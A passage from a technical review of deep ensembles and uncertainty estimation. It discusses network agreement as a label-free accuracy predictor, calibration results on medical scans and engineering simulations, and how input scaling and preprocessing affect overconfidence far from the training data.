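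This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but the models compared were not the same size. Doubling the filters in every layer multiplies the number of weights by about four, not ten. Ovadia and colleagues also found that most of an ensemble's benefit came from its first five members. A fair comparison would give a single network the same total number of weights as the ensemble and the same tuning. Dern and colleagues found that an average of many random-feature models equals one infinitely wide model, which is a reason to expect that a large enough network could sometimes catch up.

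However, making a single network larger does not change the limit of its confidence along a ray. A larger network could match an ensemble on every corruption benchmark and still be more overconfident far from the data, wherever the ensemble's members predict different classes.

### Agreement as a predictor of accuracy

If disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge, agreement between networks should reveal how accurate they are on new data, even without labels. Suppose that two networks with ten classes each have accuracy a and make unrelated mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong classes. They then give the same answer with probability

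a² + (1 − a)²/9

which is 0.81 at an accuracy of 90% and 0.38 at 60%. Agreement falls with accuracy, so one can estimate the second from the first. If the networks make the same mistakes, however, they agree on every input whatever their accuracy.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea and nine other ways of predicting accuracy without labels. They collected 1,444 trained networks and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the networks by predicted accuracy and true accuracy, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. The agreement-based method compares how often networks agree on familiar data and on shifted data.

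| Shifted data | Correlation for agreement |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.99 |
| ImageNet photographs collected again | 1.00 |
| Animals, new cameras | 0.51 |
| Photographs chosen to mislead a classifier | 0.20 |
| Blond men, after training mostly on blond women | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of an underrepresented group | −0.53 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | −0.64 |

The correlation was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than for any other method. It was weak or negative on several others, so the networks that agreed most on those datasets were not the most accurate.

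For example, most blond people in the training photographs are women and most men have dark hair, so the networks learn to use sex as a clue to hair color and confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues suggest that such overconfidence explains the failures on this kind of data. When they split a dataset of photographs and drawings by class instead of by a misleading clue, the correlations for agreement were between 0.68 and 0.92, so a small subgroup is not a problem in itself.

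The tissue samples may be a special case. Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the accuracy loss on them to batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs using averages recorded during training. When they used averages from the test images instead, the loss disappeared.

Shared errors are also what make ensembles fail along a ray, where agreement between the members would wrongly suggest high accuracy.

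### Brain scans and engineering simulations

Two studies from August 2026 tested ensembles on tasks closer to professional use. Averaging the three brain-tumour networks of Shet and colleagues lowered the calibration error on 271 held-out scans by about 0.01 in each of three tumour regions. For the whole tumour, the error fell from 0.069 to 0.059. Each network took about 29 hours to train on a data-center graphics processor.

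The ensemble was more useful on degraded scans, because its disagreement responded much more strongly to the degradation than a single network's uncertainty did. Under a severe brightness distortion, the single network's calibration error rose by a quarter, from 0.077 to 0.096. But the AUROC for using disagreement to pick out wrongly labelled points within a scan fell slightly, from about 0.87 to 0.86.

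These shifts were mild. Shet and colleagues limited their severity by visually inspecting the degraded scans, and the standard overlap score for the outlines fell only from 0.900 to 0.882. Scores fell further on patients from an external test set, where the networks often missed small additional tumours. Shet and colleagues could not check whether disagreement among the networks would have flagged those cases, and they did not test Monte Carlo dropout.

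Tangsali and colleagues tested a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its dropout rates, alongside a deep ensemble and a Gaussian process. Their networks predict physical quantities such as air pressure on a car body. On the car data, the uncertainty from all three methods was generally higher where errors were larger. On the other datasets, which cover aircraft wings and car crashes, how the methods compared depended on the dataset and the criterion, and none was best overall.

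### Where the improvement comes from

A model's overconfidence on a dataset is its average confidence minus its accuracy. If all members of an ensemble predict the same class for an input, the ensemble predicts that class too, and its confidence is the average of theirs. Averaging then improves neither accuracy nor calibration on that input. All of the reduction in overconfidence comes from inputs where the members predict different classes.

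The results of Seligmann and colleagues can be split into the two effects, treating their single network as a typical member:

| | Reduction in overconfidence | From lower confidence | From higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worst corruption | 14.2 points | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Animals, new cameras | 12.5 points | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 25.5 points | 22.3 | 3.2 |

Corrupted and unfamiliar photographs produce many such disagreements. Blur or noise removes details that identify the class and moves the input closer to the members' decision boundaries. Because those boundaries differ slightly, the input can fall on different sides of them. An input moving along a ray usually gets farther from the boundaries. If the members' slopes have the same sign, both effects in the table go to zero.

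Corrupted images also cannot be far from the training data, because their pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The longest possible image vector, an all-white image, is only about 1.9 times as long as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Hein and colleagues typically had to scale noise much further than that before their CIFAR-10 network became almost certain.

Finally, averages over a dataset can hide rare failures. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test inputs are extremely far from the training data and the ensemble is completely wrong about all of them. These inputs can change the calibration error by at most 0.001 and the Brier score by at most 0.002, far less than the differences between methods in the tables above. Negative log-likelihood is more sensitive. A single input adds 0.1 to the average if every member's logit for the wrong class is 1,000 higher than its logit for the correct class. But none of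 these metrics can reveal the problem if the test set contains no such inputs.

Compared with a single network, the CIFAR-10 ensemble of Kristiadi and colleagues was better calibrated on corrupted photographs but more confident on uniform noise.

### Does the limit matter in practice?

For image classifiers, there is a good case that moderate shifts matter more than extreme inputs. Cameras limit how bright a pixel can be, but blur, fog and new locations are common. The satellite networks were wrong about two thirds of the images from their worst region, even though none of those images was extreme. An ensemble that halves overconfidence on such images is more useful than a guarantee about images no camera can produce.

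Preprocessing can also remove the problem. Shet and colleagues subtract each scan's mean brightness and divide by its standard deviation, so a scan multiplied by 2,000 becomes the same input as the original. Seligmann and colleagues used CIFAR-10 networks containing layers with a similar effect, which divide each channel by its typical size in the image. The theorem about ReLU networks therefore does not apply to these networks, and their logits should level off when an image is scaled up.

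In tables of measurements and sensor readings, by contrast, engineers usually standardize each feature with a mean and standard deviation computed once from the training data, so an extreme value stays extreme. Suppose a temperature feature has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15. If a 16-bit sensor fails and returns its maximum reading of 65,535, the network receives a value more than 4,300 standard deviations above the mean. Even if the logit gap grows by only 0.01 per standard deviation, it would reach about 44.

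Anyone who deploys such a model should have a simple range check, which would catch a broken sensor with less computation than an ensemble. But a range check can't distinguish a fault from a real but unprecedented value, such as a record flood or a patient's extreme blood test result. It can also miss unusual combinations. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.99, a point with values of 3 and −3 may be within the range of both, yet it lies about 42 standard deviations from the mean in the direction where the training data vary least.

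The evidence on tabular data is also less favorable to ensembles, as in the health-record tests by Ulmer and colleagues. In the advertising data used by Ovadia and colleagues, the median calibration error under shift was 0.100 for the ensemble, 0.097 for a single network and 0.085 for dropout. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the categorical features had been randomly replaced.

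Even that test did not use inputs far from the training data, because it replaced categories with other categories and left the 13 numerical features unchanged, so no value went out of range. The benchmark closest to scaling a single feature is the aircraft-wing test of Tangsali and colleagues, which includes angles between wing and airflow outside the training range. However, their networks predict numbers rather than classes, so they have no softmax to hide the differences between ensemble members when they extrapolate.
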